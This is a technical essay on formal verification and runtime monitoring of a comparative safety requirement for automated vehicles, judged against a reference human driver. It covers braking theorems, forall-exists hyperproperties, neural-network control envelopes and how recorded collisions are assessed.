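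Refinement can also simplify the search for a witness. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020) explains that if β ≤ α, then α can reach any result that β can reach. An engineer can therefore prove that one simple, slow driver crashes and then prove that the full reference model allows everything this driver does. More recently, *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses refinement proofs to justify changes to a model, and *A Deductive Refinement Calculus for Differential-Algebraic Programs* (2026) extends the approach to systems that combine differential equations with algebraic constraints.

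For ordinary software, several proof systems handle forall-exists claims directly. Nagasamudram, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall*, turn them into forall-forall claims by discarding the runs of the second program that don't help. Take the earlier reference driver with a delay τ of 0.75 to 1.5 s, who needs a gap of 10τ + 6.58 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s. For a gap *d* at which the vehicle crashes, the proof has three steps:

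1. Prove that some τ in the range satisfies 10τ + 6.58 > *d*.
2. Let the driver choose τ freely, but keep only the runs that satisfy this condition.
3. Prove that every remaining run ends in a crash.

The first step prevents one from imposing a condition that no run satisfies, which would make any claim vacuously true of the remaining runs. For a vehicle with a delay of 1.2 s, which crashes only below 18.58 m, the first step succeeds with τ = 1.5 s.

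Nagasamudram and colleagues checked their theory in the proof assistant Rocq, and their prototype solved all the relevant test problems from recent work. But their method covers only programs without differential equations, so it works here only because a formula for the needed gap has replaced the equations of motion. *Encode the ∀∃ Relational Hoare Logic into Standard Hoare Logic* (2025) also reduces such claims to an established form, statements about a single program. *Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness* (2025) develops proofs about runs that never end, with a formalization in the proof assistant Coq.

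### A braking theorem

A short proof by hand gives an example of a deductive result about the comparative requirement. In separate drives, an automated vehicle and a reference driver start at the same position and speed *v*, behind a car in the same lane. Each holds its speed for a delay and then brakes at a constant rate until it reaches a final speed *u*, which may be zero. The vehicle has delay τ_A and braking rate *b*_A, and the reference driver has τ_R and *b*_R. The car ahead may move in any way, as long as it moves the same way in both drives.

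**Theorem.** If τ_A ≤ τ_R and *b*_A ≥ *b*_R, the vehicle avoids every collision with the car ahead that the reference driver avoids.

1. At time *t*, the vehicle has been braking for at least as long as the reference driver, and at least as hard. Its speed is therefore never higher than the reference driver's at the same moment.
2. Both started at the same position, so the vehicle is never further forward than the reference driver at the same moment.
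3. Suppose the vehicle reaches the car ahead at time *t*. By step 2, the reference driver's path is then level with that car or beyond it. The reference driver started behind it, so it made contact at time *t* or earlier.

This argument compares the drives at equal times. That method failed for the cars driving into a wall, but it works here because the theorem is about whether a collision happens, not the speed at impact. The argument also shows that the reference driver never crashes later than the vehicle, so the comparison needs no grace period.

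A machine-checked version can model all three cars in one program, with an arbitrary acceleration for the car ahead. The invariant would be that the vehicle is no faster and no further forward than the reference driver, and that whenever the reference driver brakes, the vehicle is already braking or has finished braking. Both drives face the same car ahead at every moment, so the program does not need to store the scenario.

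The theorem also extends the earlier shortcut for a range of delays to any movement of the car ahead. Matching the fastest driver is enough under the strict reading, and matching the slowest is enough under the lenient reading, where the slowest driver serves as the witness.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A vehicle with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s² doesn't satisfy them if the reference driver has a delay of 1.15 s and brakes at 7.6 m/s². But if the car ahead holds its speed, the vehicle needs less room than the reference driver at every closing speed up to about 37 m/s. That range includes approaching a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the limit in Regulation 157.

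### How a following car breaks the theorem

The theorem covers only collisions with the car ahead. In the merging example, suppose a car joins 20 m ahead at 15 m/s while the vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s. The automated vehicle starts braking after 0.5 s and the reference driver after 1.15 s, both at 7.6 m/s², until they match the merging car's speed. They use up 11.58 m and 18.08 m of the gap, respectively, so neither hits the car.

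The next case adds a follower 11 m behind, also at 25 m/s. Its driver is looking in the mirror when the car merges, looks ahead again after 1.2 s, sees brake lights and starts braking equally hard at 2 s. The driver responds the same way in both drives, because the brake lights ahead are on at 1.2 s in each.

The reference driver starts braking 0.85 s before the follower, so the follower loses 8.5 m of its 11 m gap and avoids a collision. The automated vehicle starts braking 1.5 s before the follower, which would then need a 15 m gap to avoid a collision. It has only 11 m, so it hits the vehicle after about 2.3 s, at a closing speed of nearly 8 m/s. If a collision from behind counts, the vehicle has broken the comparative rule by reacting faster than the reference driver. The follower moves in the same way in both drives until contact, so the verdict is the same whether the rule compares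 movements or policies.

The proof fails at its second step. Being further back than the reference driver protects the vehicle from the car ahead but brings it closer to the car behind. If neither the vehicle nor the reference driver reacts to the car behind, any vehicle that falls behind the reference driver's position fails in some scenario, because the car behind could copy the reference driver's movements from just behind, never touch the reference driver, and still hit the vehicle.

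A theorem about all collisions therefore needs an assumption about followers. If a follower is initially travelling at the same speed as the vehicle, starts braking at most ρ seconds after it, and brakes equally hard to the same final speed, a gap larger than (*v* − *u*)ρ is enough to prevent a collision. With ρ = 1 s, this is 10 m in the example. The rule could instead exclude rear-end collisions, but then a vehicle could brake hard for no reason without violating the rule.

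Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) met a different form of the same conflict in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They proved that a car on a single lane avoids collisions with one other car, either ahead or behind. If the planned acceleration isn't safe, the controller brakes when the other car is ahead and accelerates when it is behind. A car between two others can't do both at once, so the two proofs together don't cover that case.

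### What relative completeness promises

Differential dynamic logic has a completeness theorem that seems to imply a computer could find these proofs without help. According to *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (2018), it reduces the verification of hybrid systems completely to the study of differential equations. Every true formula of the logic, including both readings of the requirement, has a proof from the logic's rules plus true statements about differential equations, so the logic needs no further rules for loops, choices or sequences.

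The theorem is relative because it assumes the true statements about differential equations. No algorithm can list all of those statements, and none can decide for every moving system whether it reaches a collision. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) point out in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* that no sound set of rules that a computer can apply will prove every true formula of the logic.

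They also prove that every true formula in a useful class has a proof from the rules alone, so a computer that tries all possible proofs eventually finds it. Formulas in this class express that a system can reach a certain state, and they use strict inequalities so that a sufficiently small disturbance doesn't make a true formula false. Unlike the approximate methods for real arithmetic, this proof search doesn't require choosing an error δ.

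A violation of the strict reading has this form, because it consists of one vehicle run with a crash and one reference run with an escape. If the vehicle's path overlaps the other car and the reference driver escapes, each by some positive distance, an exhaustive search will find a proof of the violation. But if the vehicle meets the requirement, the search may run forever. A violation of the lenient reading doesn't have this form, because it includes the claim that every reference run escapes.

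Some individual steps are fully automatic. *Differential Equation Axiomatization* proves that the rules can decide whether a proposed invariant, written in real arithmetic, stays true under given differential equations. Computing where a system can go over a limited time is also largely automatic, but the programs that do it contain mistakes. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) convert the output of such programs into proofs that a separate checker, written in Lean 4, can verify. In doing so, they found that two existing programs had errors that could produce wrong guarantees.

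These calculations give outer approximations, which can't in general supply a witness for the lenient reading. But if an engineer has chosen the reference driver's reaction, the driver has only one run, and that run must crash if every position in the computed region is a collision.

The creative part of the proof is therefore finding the invariants, a way to align the two drives, and a witness. The braking theorem uses an ordering of speeds and positions as its invariant, compares the drives at equal times, and takes the slowest driver as the witness. For impact speeds, the drives are compared at equal distances. If the best reaction depends on what the other cars do, the witness has to be a rule that selects a reference run for each vehicle run. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) notes that deductive tools for hyperproperties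 often need user guidance, and that even some model checkers require the user to supply witnesses.

### Vehicles driven by neural networks

A neural network doesn't have a short program to analyse line by line, so the usual approach is to prove that a set of permitted actions, called a control envelope, is safe, and then ensure that the network stays inside it. In the train example, the envelope always permits braking but permits acceleration only if there is enough room.

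Prebet and colleagues applied this to a simulated motorway car whose network chooses whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. They proved that the envelope prevents collisions for a drive of any length, even if reaction times and braking power vary within limits. They then used refinement to show that a controller with the network's three outputs, restricted to safe actions, does only what the proven model allows.

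Their theorem is not comparative. It assumes that the car starts far enough back to stop even if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. At 25 m/s behind a car doing 15 m/s, with both braking at 7.6 m/s², the gap must be more than 26.3 m. The reference driver with a delay of 1.15 s needs only 18.08 m if the other car holds its speed. The theorem doesn't cover gaps between these two values, even though a collision there would be preventable.

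The network itself was unsafe. An exhaustive analysis found 14,917 input regions where the network chose an action outside the envelope. Simulations starting from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. A second network had no crashes in 1,000 test drives behind hard-braking cars, but the analysis found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations starting from them produced thousands of crashes.

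Such a network can still drive safely if a monitor checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. In 1,000 simulated drives behind a car making an emergency stop, the first network crashed 996 times without the monitor and never with it. For the comparative requirement, a monitor based on the braking theorem could force the vehicle to brake no later than the reference driver and at least as hard. If the monitor always intervenes in time, the result applies to every network, but only to collisions with the car ahead.

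The guarantee also depends on whether the real vehicle behaves like the model. Prebet and colleagues found that even their simulator did not match the model. With its default settings, the "brake" action could make the car speed up, because it only lowered a target speed that might still be above the current one. In 221 cases, the simulated car crashed despite emergency braking, although the proof had ruled out such crashes. They came from the simulator's coarse time steps and disappeared with finer ones. Feng and colleagues reduce the dependence on a fixed model by using a monitor to estimate unknown quantities during the drive, such as how strongly a train responds to its brakes. The guarantee then holds only with a certain probability, because the measurements are noisy.

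A comparative rule defines its reference driver as a set of equations, so a proof about those equations is a proof about the standard itself. Only the model of the vehicle and its surroundings can differ from reality. The network in the motorway study receives the positions and speeds of the other cars as numbers, and the proof assumes they are correct. The proof therefore wouldn't rule out the earlier collision with the flatbed trailer, which the vehicle hit because its sensors detected it late.

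## What changes when the set of scenarios has no bound?

The braking theorem covers infinitely many scenarios, because the speeds can have any value and the car ahead can move in any way. Whether a proof can cover an infinite set depends on what makes the set infinite. A proof can cover every real-valued gap and speed, and under certain conditions any number of road users and a drive of any length. But roads also contain layouts and objects that nobody has listed, and a proof can't cover a situation that its model doesn't describe. In such a situation, the comparison with a reference driver may have no answer.

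### Every gap and every speed

A proof handles real-valued parameters by treating them as symbols. Suppose the other car holds its speed, and each driver brakes at a constant rate *b* after a delay τ. At a closing speed *v*, a driver needs a gap of *v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*). The automated vehicle (A) meets the requirement at every gap if it needs no more room than the reference driver (R). Dividing by *v* turns this into

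*v*(1/(2*b*_A) − 1/(2*b*_R)) ≤ τ_R − τ_A.

This gives the earlier limit of about 37 m/s for a vehicle that reacts faster than the reference driver but brakes less hard. One line of algebra covers every gap and every closing speed up to that limit.

Testing can't do this directly, so authorities look for a few scenarios that represent the rest. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, proposes a "severity envelope". The manufacturer identifies the most severe scenarios of each type, on the assumption that a vehicle that responds safely to these also responds safely to all milder ones.

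The scenarios to test for a comparative rule are those in which the reference driver only just avoids a crash, not the most severe ones. In the earlier example with a closing speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle needs a gap of 18.58 m to avoid a crash and the reference driver needs 18.08 m. If a car cuts in 2 m ahead, both crash, so the vehicle has not broken the rule. At 50 m, neither crashes. The vehicle breaks the rule only when the gap is between 18.08 and 18.58 m. One test per closing speed, at the smallest gap where the reference driver avoids a crash, is enough if a vehicle that avoids a crash at one gap also does so at every larger gap. That condition needs its own proof, because a vehicle might respond at once to a car that cuts in at 20 m, yet mistake one that cuts in at 60 m for a roadside object until it is too late to brake.

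A small set of parameters can also describe only movements of a certain shape. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, examined the shapes that Regulation 157 uses. They took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of a car braking ahead from drone recordings of German motorways, and replaced the following vehicle with driver models. None of the recordings contained a collision or near-collision, so they simulated each case at ten following distances, from 2 s of travel down to 0.2 s. They then reduced the other cars' movements to a few parameters and ran the simulations again.

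Simplifying the other car's movement changed the results. The regulation describes a car that cuts in at a constant forward speed, and allowing it a constant acceleration brought the results closer to those with the recorded movements. When the car ahead braked with the regulation's simplified deceleration, the driver model often avoided failures (collisions or near misses) that it had with the recorded braking. If the reference driver crashes with the real movement but not with the simplified one, the assessment labels the collision preventable even though this driver couldn't have prevented it.

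De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the chosen parameters. A proof needs the same justification, because a theorem about every steady deceleration, unlike the braking theorem, doesn't cover a car that brakes, releases the pedal and brakes again.

### Any number of road users

Parameterized verification is the problem of deciding whether a requirement holds for every number of participants. A model checker can check a road with five cars and then one with six, but it can't check every number this way because there are infinitely many. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable, even if the system is finite for each number of participants.

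The proof constructs a family of systems from any computer program. System *n* runs the program for *n* steps and enters a bad state if the program has halted by then. Each system is finite and easy to check, but all of them are safe only if the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

Some families have a cutoff, a number *c* such that if a requirement holds for up to *c* participants, it holds for any number. In 1995, E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi found cutoffs for identical processes that pass a token round a ring. For properties that concern any two of the processes, it is enough to check rings of up to four. They assume that the token carries no information and that the properties don't count individual steps.

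The most relevant proof for cars is in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011), which proves that a straight motorway with any number of cars and lanes stays free of collisions if every car follows the same control rules. The proof uses an extension of differential dynamic logic with indexed variables, such as *x*(*i*) for the position of car *i*, so that a formula can begin with "for every car". *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) gives proof rules for this logic and applies them to a road on which new cars keep appearing.

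The proof starts with two cars. Every car can brake at a rate of at least *b* and at most *B*. A follower at position *x*_f with speed *v*_f is safely behind a leader at *x*_l with speed *v*_l if *x*_f < *x*_l and

*x*_f + *v*_f²/(2*b*) < *x*_l + *v*_l²/(2*B*).

The left side is the furthest point where the follower could stop, and the right side is the nearest point where the leader could. As in the train example, the controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the follower would still be safe at the next decision, even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. Loos and colleagues proved with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that a follower that starts safely behind its leader stays safely behind it.

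If each car meets this condition with the car directly ahead, it also meets it with every car further ahead in the lane. Suppose car 3 is safely behind car 2, and car 2 is safely behind car 1. Car 3's furthest stopping point is before car 2's nearest one. Car 2's nearest stopping point can't be beyond its furthest, which is before car 1's nearest. So car 3 is also safely behind car 1. Only the two-car part of the proof uses the equations of motion, so an engineer who changes the controller has to repeat only that part.

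The same property covers lane changes. If car 2 leaves the lane, car 3 is already safely behind its new leader. A car may enter a lane only if it will be safely behind the car in front and the car behind will be safely behind it. During the change, the model counts the car as being in both lanes.

The entry condition excludes the situations that a comparative rule is about. With *b* = *B* = 7.6 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s may enter ahead of one travelling at 25 m/s only if the gap exceeds 26.3 m, the same distance that the proof for the neural network required. The model therefore excludes cut-ins at 17 or 20 m, where the verdict depends on the reference driver. The automated vehicle then has no collisions, so it meets the comparative requirement under both readings, whoever the reference driver is.

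### Comparing two drivers in the same traffic

Suppose a car does cut in at 20 m. The comparison is then between two versions of the traffic, one with the automated vehicle and one with the reference driver. In a single lane where drivers react only to the car in front, the cars ahead move the same way in both versions, so the braking theorem applies however many there are.

The cars behind move differently in the two versions, and the argument of Loos and colleagues doesn't apply here because their condition concerns two cars in one drive. A comparison has to relate the gap between two cars in one drive to the gap between the same cars in the other, and such a relation need not carry from one pair of cars to the next along the lane.

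For example, suppose every vehicle slows from 25 m/s to 15 m/s. The automated vehicle brakes at 7.6 m/s² and the reference driver at 6 m/s². The car behind reacts 1 s later and brakes as hard as the vehicle in front of it, so it loses 10 m of its 11 m gap in both versions. A lorry follows 11 m behind that car, reacts another 1 s later and can brake at only 6 m/s². In the reference driver's version, the lorry also loses 10 m and avoids a collision. In the automated vehicle's version, it would lose 11.75 m, so it hits the car.

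The comparative formula counts only the automated vehicle's own collisions, so it excludes this crash unless the lorry pushes the car into the automated vehicle. A rule that also counted crashes among other road users would need a proof about the whole queue.

If the other road users follow fixed paths whoever is driving, as in the simulations of Regulation 157, the strict reading has a simple cutoff. Assume that each driver responds to at most *m* other road users during a scenario, and that removing one to which a driver doesn't respond leaves that driver's run possible. Assume also that a scenario stays in the agreed range when some road users are removed. Now take a crowded scenario in which the vehicle crashes and some reference run escapes:

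1. Keep the road users to which the vehicle responded, at most *m* of them.
2. Keep those to which the reference driver responded, at most another *m*. The reference driver may have escaped only because it had already slowed down for one of them.
3. Keep the one that the vehicle hit, and remove everyone else.

The vehicle makes the same movements and has the same collision. The reference driver also makes the same movements, with fewer obstacles around it, so it still avoids a collision. Every violation therefore has a smaller version with at most 2*m* + 1 other road users. If each driver responds to only one car, checking scenarios with up to three other road users is enough.

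Under the lenient reading, a violation requires every reference run to escape, and different runs may respond to different cars. If there are *r* possible runs, the same argument gives a limit of (*r* + 1)*m* + 1, provided that the cars kept determine which reference runs are possible. If there are infinitely many reactions, the argument may give no limit. It fails for both readings if the other road users react to one another, because a car that stays in the scenario may have been responding to one that was removed.

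### Drives of any length

For a single system, a loop invariant covers drives of any length. In the proof by Loos and colleagues, the invariant is that every car is safely behind the next. Comparing systems is harder, because the lenient requirement has the form "for every crash there is a crash", and without a time limit the second crash may come at any later moment.

On a finite model, an algorithm can decide whether a vehicle meets the lenient requirement. On a model with infinitely many states, neither a search for proofs nor a search for counterexamples is sure to end. For example, suppose a computer program takes a whole number as input. In scenario *n*, the automated vehicle crashes at the first step, while the reference driver's model runs the program on input *n* and crashes if the program halts. The vehicle then meets the lenient requirement if and only if the program halts on every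 input.

No procedure can confirm in every case that a program halts on all inputs, or in every case that it fails to. This is worse than the ordinary halting problem, where running a program that halts for long enough confirms that it does. Here, an hour of driving without a crash doesn't refute the claim that the reference driver crashes in every scenario, and proving that claim requires establishing a crash in each of infinitely many scenarios. The reference driver in this construction has one run per scenario, so the strict reading has the same problem.

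A time limit makes it possible to find any violation by search. If every scenario ends after *N* steps and the model allows finitely many choices at each step, a computer can check any one scenario completely. By checking the scenarios in order, it will eventually reach one that breaks the requirement, if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and only a proof can show that the requirement holds.

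The grace period in the corrected formula has the same effect without limiting the length of the drive. The reference driver must crash within *k* steps of the vehicle's first contact, so there are only finitely many reference runs to check for each vehicle crash.

An engineer can also cut a long drive into short episodes and prove the requirement for each. The proof must cover every state in which an episode can begin, including difficult ones, such as when a second car cuts in while the vehicle is still braking for the first.

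### Scenarios without a reference driver

Suppose a deer runs onto the motorway and stops in the lane 80 m ahead of an automated vehicle doing 25 m/s. The vehicle doesn't recognize the deer and hits it. The driver models in Regulation 157 cover only cut-ins, cut-outs and braking by another car, so their equations don't determine whether the reference driver would have avoided the deer.

Nobody has specified what the reference driver does here, so "the reference driver would have avoided the deer" is neither true nor false. This differs from undecidability, where every question has a correct answer but no single algorithm can find all the answers.

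The formulas still give a result without a reference run, but the strict reading, normally the more demanding one, becomes the more permissive. Every vehicle collision counts as a violation under the lenient reading, because no run can serve as the witness, while none does under the strict reading, because there is no reference run that avoids the collision.

Programmers may fill the gap without noticing that they are setting a safety standard. If they leave the model running with no reaction to animals, it drives into the deer. If they treat the deer like a stationary car, a driver with a delay of 1.15 s and braking of 7.6 m/s² stops in 69.9 m and avoids it. The verdict on the automated vehicle changes accordingly:

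| Reference driver's response to the deer | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| No run in the model | breach | permitted |
| Holds its speed and hits the deer | permitted | permitted |
| Brakes as it would for a car | breach | breach |

An assessor therefore needs a third verdict, "undefined", for scenarios outside the reference driver's scope, and some other standard to apply there.

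### Extending the reference driver

One way to shrink the undefined region is to build reference drivers for more types of scenario. The models in Regulation 157 apply only when one car follows another, so Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Safety assessment for autonomous vehicles*, built one for motorway merging. Their model decides using an interpretable form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A separate controller then enforces safety constraints. In challenging merging scenarios, the model drove more safely than human drivers.

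That result is good for a driver but mixed for a standard, which may then require more than human care, as it may with model 2. The verdict on a merge also depends on how the assessor models the other drivers.

The simulations of de Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that a model that works tolerably in one type of scenario may do badly in another. They compared four reference models that respond only by braking. In 3,620 simulated cut-ins, model 1 had 538 collisions and model 2 had 387. In 4,820 simulations with a car braking ahead, model 1 had 1,303 collisions and model 2 had 15. Model 1 ignores the deceleration of the car ahead, so it brakes too late. A vehicle judged against model 1 could be excused for a collision in 27% of these simulations, compared with 0.3% for model 2. Many of the simulations began at unrealistically short distances, so the percentages don't describe ordinary traffic,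 but both models were tested in the same simulations.

### Rules that go beyond their own lists

Some rules avoid the problem by setting fixed requirements for the situations they list. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in town or on rural roads to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. An assessor can check both requirements on the vehicle's own trace.

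For automated valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, including those that cut in or cross. The rule has no exception for unpreventable collisions, so it needs no reference driver. It is realistic only because the speed limit is 30 km/h.

Neither regulation's list is meant to be complete. The 2022 regulation calls its scenarios a minimum set and requires manufacturers to generate others that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations and to document their method. Manufacturers should not limit the parameters to values already in databases. The standard is an overall risk no higher than that of manual driving in comparable services, with 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. The valet parking rules describe their scenarios as basic test cases and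 let the approval authority add others. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation likewise requires a safety case for the entire driving task.

DGITM says a list of scenarios can't be enough, because if passing it counted as a demonstration of safety, the regulator would become responsible for having chosen the right scenarios. It still sees a more modest use for lists. If a manufacturer has overlooked a listed scenario that its vehicle could meet, the authority has reason to suspect that it has overlooked other foreseeable ones too. DGITM also concedes that methods for generating scenarios can't verify that every foreseeable scenario is included.

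A proof of the comparative requirement has the same limitation, because its "for every scenario" covers only the scenarios in the model. If monitoring on the road reveals a new kind of situation, engineers have to add it to the model, specify what the reference driver does in it, and extend the proof.

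## Can a recorded collision show that the requirement is broken?

Under the strict reading, one recorded collision and one simulation in which the reference driver avoids it are enough to show that a vehicle breaks the comparative requirement. This is easier than proving that the vehicle meets the requirement, because a single counterexample refutes a claim about every scenario. Under the lenient reading, the collision breaks the requirement only if the reference driver avoids it with every possible reaction, and showing that requires a separate proof.

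### The evidence each reading needs

Suppose that an automated vehicle closing at 10 m/s hits a car that cut in 21.8 m ahead, and that the recording is exact. The reference driver again brakes at 7.6 m/s² after a delay τ between 0.75 and 1.5 s, and therefore needs a gap of 10τ + 6.58 m to avoid a collision.

Under the strict reading, the assessor can pick one delay, such as 1 s, and run one simulation. The simulated driver needs 16.58 m to stop and avoids the other car with more than 5 m to spare, so the vehicle has broken the requirement. Together, the recorded drive and the simulated one are the kind of finite evidence that makes the strict requirement hypersafety, as long as the scenario has a time limit.

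Under the lenient reading, the same simulation can't show that the vehicle broke the requirement, because a slower driver might have crashed. Simulating delays of 0.8, 0.9 and so on up to 1.4 s isn't enough either, because all of those drivers would also escape at a gap of 21 m, where a driver with a delay of 1.45 s crashes. But the needed gap grows with τ, so no driver in the range needs more than 21.58 m. The actual gap is 22 cm longer, so every reference run escapes and the vehicle has broken the lenient requirement too. This argument covers infinitely many reactions only because the drivers differ in nothing but their delay.

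One reference run with a crash is enough to clear the vehicle under the lenient reading. Under the strict reading, the manufacturer has to prove that every reference run crashes.

Many real conflicts probably fall between the two. Roy-Singh and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who crosses the stop line at a junction into a car's path. They simulate the car's driver with a range of reaction times and find a 50% chance of no collision, a 30% chance of property damage and a 20% chance of injury. If an automated vehicle hit this cyclist, the collision would breach the requirement under the strict reading but not under the lenient one.

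Waymo has published a comparison of this kind for a real collision. On 23 January 2026, one of its driverless cars struck a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

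If that model has one run per scenario, the collision wasn't preventable, and the car met the requirement under both readings. If attentive drivers can react in several ways, the published run still shows that the car met the requirement under the lenient reading, but not under the strict one, because another attentive driver might have avoided the child. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also warned that the comparison is "not that simple". One complication is that a comparison starting when the child emerges from behind a parked car leaves out whether a careful driver would have passed the school more slowly.

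### What observation alone can establish

A monitor is a program that reads traces as a system produces them and reports a verdict. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) defines when a monitor may report one. A finite set of partial traces permanently violates a formula if, however those traces continue and whatever traces are added, the resulting set of complete traces violates the formula. It permanently satisfies the formula if every such resulting set satisfies it. A formula is monitorable if, whatever the monitor has seen so far, some further observation would establish permanent violation or permanent satisfaction.

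*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two main ways traces can arrive. In the parallel model, a fixed number of traces advance together, as when several copies of a program run side by side. In the sequential model, traces arrive one after another, with or without a limit on their number. Recordings from vehicles on the road arrive sequentially and without a limit.

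For formulas with only "for all" quantifiers, such as the strict reading, the standard sequential algorithm has four steps:

1. Translate the part after the quantifiers into an automaton that reads two traces together and reaches an error state if they violate it.
2. Store every trace. When a new one arrives, pair it with itself and with each stored trace, in both orders.
3. Advance the automaton for each pair as the new trace grows.
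4. If a pair reaches the error state, report the two traces as evidence.

When a monitor has stored *n* traces, a new trace adds 2*n* + 1 pairs to check. Finkbeiner and colleagues reduce this number by discarding traces that add no further requirements for later ones. Under the strict reading, a monitor would need to keep only vehicle runs with a crash and reference runs without one, since no other trace can be part of a violation.

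Under the lenient reading, observation alone can't show that the requirement is broken or that it holds. If a vehicle crash has no matching reference crash yet, the next trace might supply one, and even if every crash so far has a match, the next trace might contain an unmatched crash in a new scenario.

Stucki and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for formulas of the form ∀π ∃π'. G *F*, where *F* compares the two traces at each step. Such a formula is non-monitorable exactly when some state doesn't match itself and every state has at least one conceivable match. If every state matched itself, each trace would be its own witness and the formula would always be true, as in the early version of the comparative formula, where any crash could be excused by comparing it with itself. If some state had no conceivable match, a single trace containing it would prove a violation. The comparative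 formula has a slightly different form, but the two ways of extending the record rule out a verdict for the same reason.

Finkbeiner and colleagues show that a monitor can still reach a verdict if the number of traces is limited, because it can check every combination once the last trace is in. For driving, this check would establish only that nobody recorded a crash by the reference driver, but the requirement depends on whether that driver could have crashed.

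### Computing the reference driver's runs

Because the reference driver's equations are known, a monitor can compute the reference runs instead of observing them on the road. It only has to observe the vehicle. Stucki and colleagues call this gray-box monitoring when the monitor has an approximate model of the system, and white-box monitoring when the model is exact. Black-box monitoring uses no model. A monitor that compares the vehicle with the reference driver can use an exact model of the reference driver and no model of the vehicle.

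They tested the method on a privacy rule with the forall-exists form, which forbids a program from collecting details that can't affect its result. One of their programs calculates a road toll from the hours at which a car passes three stations and the number of people in it. One recorded trip passed the first station at 20:00 and another at 2:00. A solver proved that the toll is the same for both hours whatever the other inputs are, so the program was collecting more than it needed. The monitor observed only two trips, but the proof covered every value of the other inputs, just as refuting the lenient reading requires a proof about every reaction. On four small programs, the monitor found violations in randomly generated traces in under a second, after up to half a minute of program analysis.

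Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, make the division explicit in the formula. Some quantifiers range over observed traces, and others over traces that a function called a generator constructs. The constructed traces can include runs that the monitored system would never produce, which suits a hypothetical driver. Let *T* be the set of vehicle drives, and let ref(π) be the set of all reference runs in the surroundings that π records, up to the time limit *N*. The lenient requirement becomes

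**∀π ∈ *T* ∃π' ∈ ref(π). F_N coll_π → F_N coll_π'**

and the strict one has ∀π' instead of ∃π'. The only quantifier over observed traces is now "for all", so a single recorded crash can refute either version.

A generator may only approximate the set of reference runs, and the approximation errors that are safe when reporting a breach are the opposite of those that are safe in a proof. A reported breach of the lenient requirement is sound only if ref(π) contains every true reference run, because a missing run might have ended in a crash and excused the vehicle. For the strict requirement, the driver model must allow the reference run that avoids the collision.

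Chalupa and colleagues compared monitors with and without a generator on 30 programs, using a forall-exists security requirement and 200 recorded traces per program. In seven cases, the monitor without a generator reported a violation, although the one with a generator found a witness for every combination it checked. The simpler monitor reported these violations because the witnesses existed but were not among the recorded traces. Under the lenient reading, the same mistake would cause a permitted collision to be reported as a violation.

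Generators also help a monitor refute the strict reading, although in theory it could do so from recordings alone. In another experiment, a robot had to visit the same areas whenever it received the same instructions. With a generator, the monitor typically found a violation after one or two traces. Without one, it often needed hundreds, and it never found a violation when the instructions listed more than nine areas, because two recorded runs almost never had the same instructions. Two recorded drives are even less likely to have identical traffic.

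Continuous motion and drivers with many choices are still difficult to handle when computing the runs. A sound monitor may therefore return "unknown", but any definite result must be correct. The task is still much smaller than proving the whole requirement, because the record fixes the scenario and the monitor only has to cover the driver's reactions.

### When the record fits several scenarios

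Real records contain measurement errors and gaps, so a reconstruction is a set *E* of possible scenarios. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors for such cases. They return "true" or "false" only if that result is the same for every run compatible with the observations, and "?" otherwise.

For a recorded collision, the vehicle's crash is certain, so the verdict depends only on what the reference driver does in each scenario *e* in *E*. With *r* for a run in R(*e*), the possible verdicts are:

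| The requirement is broken in | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| all reconstructions | for every *e*, some *r* escapes | for every *e*, every *r* escapes |
| at least one | for some *e*, some *r* escapes | for some *e*, every *r* escapes |
| none | for every *e*, every *r* crashes | for every *e*, some *r* crashes |

Suppose the gap of 21.8 m is accurate to within 0.5 m, so the true value lies between 21.3 and 22.3 m. Under the strict reading, the vehicle broke the requirement in every reconstruction, because the fastest driver needs only 14.08 m. Under the lenient reading, it did so only if the gap was at least 21.58 m, so the record doesn't show whether the vehicle broke the requirement. An assessor who used only the best estimate would report a breach by 22 cm without showing that the measurement could be off by up to 50 cm.

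Errors in speed also matter. At a closing speed of 10.2 m/s, the slowest driver needs 22.14 m instead of 21.58 m. The time of contact can narrow the set, because the gap and the speeds must together be consistent with it.

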